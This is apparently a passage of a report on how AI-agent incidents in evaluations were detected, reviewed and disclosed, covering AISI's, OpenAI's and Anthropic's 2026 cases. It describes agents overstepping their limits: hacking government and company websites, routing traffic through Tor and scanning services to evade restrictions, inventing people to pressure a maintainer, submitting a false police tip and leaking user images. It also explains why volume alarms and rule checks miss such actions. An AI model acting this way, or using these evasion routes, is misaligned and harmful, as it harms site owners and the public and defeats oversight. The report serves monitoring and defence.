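2. Alarm or search: software flags the action as it happens, or a later search finds it.
3. Human review: a person reads the record and works out what the agent did.
4. Notification: the agent's operator tells the people affected.

The operator's detection delay ends when a person reviews what the agent did, but the owner of a website that the agent misused often also has to wait to be notified.

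### AISI's alarm on an unusual route

On 25 July 2026 AISI began an evaluation in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of protected data. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through the anonymity network Tor. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

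AISI then reviewed every run with automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The data's route through Tor set off the alarm. AISI calls the transfers unusual but gives no size or threshold for them. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. If GitHub had let it connect directly, the agent could have proposed the same malicious code without setting off this alarm.

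Several of the other actions would have involved very little data. AISI does not give sizes, so the amounts below are estimates based on its descriptions and on OpenAI's (2026) account of what GPT-5.6 Sol did.

| Action | Likely data sent out | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Code change proposed on GitHub through Tor | Small | The Tor connection; the code |
| Comments from invented people | A few lines each | The text |
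| Public notes offering to work with other agents | A few lines each | The text |
| Accounts opened with outside network services | A few form fields | A registration the task didn't require |
| A server in the test environment opened to the internet | Perhaps none | The new connection; the tool call that created it |

A volume alarm would probably have missed all five. The Tor alarm could have caught the comments and notes if the agent sent them over Tor, but it did not cover ordinary connections. In the last case, OpenAI reports no evidence that any real outside system contacted the server, so there may have been no transfer to measure.

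AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and that a monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. The instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack, so such a monitor could have let the agents download tools from anywhere but held any attempt to post, register or upload outside those networks. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls.

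It also helped that AISI had only 122 runs to read. OpenAI and Anthropic had to search vastly more.

### OpenAI's search of its old runs

The agent that broke into the Australian website was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), it broke into a statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, puts the breach at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time.

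IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's list of what happened. At Services Australia, the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says the agent did not reach individual patient records. The list also includes three other public bodies. At one of them, Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system.

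OpenAI found all this because the Hugging Face intrusion in July prompted it to review earlier training and evaluation runs, of which there were billions. Its security team had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened. The records evidently existed, so the delay came from waiting for someone to search them, and it might have been much longer without the intrusion.

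The Australian government didn't notice the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why the government's systems had failed to detect it.

Outsiders found related activity without access to OpenAI's logs or the government's. On 23 September the research lab Transluce published its evidence from urlquery.net, a free service that opens web addresses and reports on what it finds. The agents had used the service to reach sites that restricted direct access, and many of the resulting reports were public. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, and attempts to hack three providers of public data:

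| Target | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May |
| Data USA, which publishes US government data | 28 May |
| AIHW | 20–21 June |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that the agents tried only a few attacks on each target, and that Transluce saw no evidence that any succeeded. At AIHW, a firewall blocked the agents, which then fetched the file they wanted, already public, from a server used for testing the website. Transluce tied the AIHW and Data USA attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own.

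The earliest clear case of an agent using urlquery.net in this way dates from 6 March, so evidence had been public for more than six months. But the public reports are incomplete, and an agent had also tried to register an account, which would have let it keep its scans private. AIHW's dates fall after the Medicare breach, but the parliamentary timeline puts a failed attempt on AIHW before the breach, so the agents probably tried more than once.

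A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported that agents had also tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada. Some of the new evidence came from a Portuguese web archive that could also fetch pages on request. They found no case of the agents reaching non-public information.

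Services like these hide the real destination, as the Microsoft relays did in EchoLeak. OpenAI's logs would show only a connection to a reputable scanning service or archive, and the target would see a request coming from that service.

### Anthropic's searches and the false tip

Anthropic also began by searching for hacking. It started reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding some in which Claude might have reached the internet. The review found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents were in April.

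By September the search had covered 481 million transcripts, and the number of incidents had risen to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four runs.

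Hypothetical error rates illustrate how much work a search of that size can create. If a model read 481 million transcripts and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, people would have 48,100 false alarms to check. At five minutes each, that would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of work for one person. A second model that cleared 99 per cent of those flags would cut the work to about 40 hours, but reviewers would not see any real incident it cleared by mistake.

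A search also finds only what it is designed to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that searched recent internal evaluations for sandbox escapes and for faults in how staff had set up the sandbox. They found setup faults but no escape that reached outside resources. The false tip was neither, because the test that produced it was supposed to use live websites.

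In that test, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On 18 July, one page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to remember somebody "matching the description" near the street named on the page. reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports that Claude left the name and contact fields blank. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

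Anthropic found it on 28 September and stopped the testing process responsible. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers this and other cases. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

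Anthropic's first search had started five days after Claude sent the tip, but it covered hacking tests. A company that searches all its transcripts for harmful actions every 30 days would flag such a tip after 15 days on average, if the search recognised it as harmful. With a daily search, the average wait would be half a day.

### Why one web form escapes a volume alarm

The false tip was about 35 words long. Loading an ordinary web page often involves far more data, so a volume limit low enough to catch the tip would also stop the agent from browsing. A running total would not help, because Claude could do harm with a single message.

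The other checks on outgoing data do no better here:

| Check | What it would find in the tip |
|---|---|
| New destination | A new site, but the test chose its sites at random, so nearly all were new |
| Secrets or internal data | None |
| Rate of submissions | One form |
| Type of action | A form submission, like a search of a library catalogue |
| Content and purpose | An invented witness statement addressed to the police |

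Only the last check distinguishes the tip from a harmless form submission. To apply it, a reviewer needs the text Claude entered, the page it came from and some evidence of what Claude knew. The trace would usually contain these, but a log entry such as "form submitted, 1 KB" contains none of them.

Shavit's audit compares the action with the user's request, which would have worked badly here because no user had asked for anything specific. Claude had invented the task itself, so if the task was to send a tip, a plan drawn from it would have permitted the submission. ActGuard would also have had no planted instruction to trace.

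A check against Anthropic's written rules might also have missed the false tip. The rules barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. A false tip is arguably destructive, since it can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, but a model checking for broken rules might not make that connection. It would be better to ask the reviewing model what would happen if the recipient believed the message.

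As with delete commands, a monitor should hold a submission until the review is finished. Anthropic has built a classifier that does this for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says it now also has tools to detect and block actions like the false tip.

As a simpler precaution, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Tests of form-filling can use copies of websites, where a false tip reaches nobody. Copies are a poorer test of how an agent handles the real web, but that seems acceptable until Anthropic can show that its monitor reliably catches harmful forms.

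### Telling the people affected

Dates from the three organisations make it possible to match most of the delay to the stages where it occurred. Recording does not appear to have caused a long delay in any of these cases, unlike at Copilot and Cowork, where log coverage had gaps.

| Case | Alarm or search | Human review | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation | Up to 3 days | Began within minutes | 6 days until AISI told OpenAI |
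| OpenAI, Medicare breach | At most 54 days, including review | Included in the search | 29 days until the first email |
| Anthropic, false tip | 72 days, including review | Included in the search | 9 days until it told the police |
| OpenAI, users' images | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI says it cannot notify the users |

AISI told GitHub before publishing its account in early August, and they worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the GitHub users the agents had contacted. Anthropic told each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Philadelphia's police found the tip in the website's records once they knew to look for it. They called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable", although most of the delay came before Anthropic knew.

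OpenAI was much slower to report what it had found. It sent its first email about the Medicare breach 83 days after the breach happened and 29 days after its security team had written it up. News reports of a delay of almost three months combine the time OpenAI took to find the breach with the time it took to report it, which was fully under its control.

The email then went to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, and staff first noticed it during a daily check about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after the email. Services Australia could check the inbox more often, but a company reporting a break-in by its own agent should also telephone.

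The email was wrong about credentials. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but the company's later public statement lists them among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had no reason to replace the credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

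A late notice can also arrive after the evidence is gone. Suppose a website keeps its access logs for 60 days. If OpenAI had told the site's owner on day 54, the owner could still have traced what the agent did, but by day 83 the site would have deleted those entries. Operators should therefore send a first notice as soon as they have a time, a target and the agent's network address, and correct the details later.

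OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to public image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, but anyone who had one could open the image. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error* reports that the users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and that the agents posted the images before OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems in August. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* notes that the company has not said exactly when the agents posted them, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how long detection took.

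OpenAI has had most of the images removed. It can't notify the affected users because it stripped identifying details from the images before using them in research. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from "reassociating" the images with the people who provided them.

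Removing the details protects users if someone steals the research data, but here it also kept them from learning of a leak. OpenAI could keep a separate, encrypted record linking each image to an account and open it only after a leak. That record would be a privacy risk, and the images would no longer be truly anonymous. Without one, OpenAI can still send a general notice to everyone whose images were eligible for training, though few could tell whether their images were among the 53.
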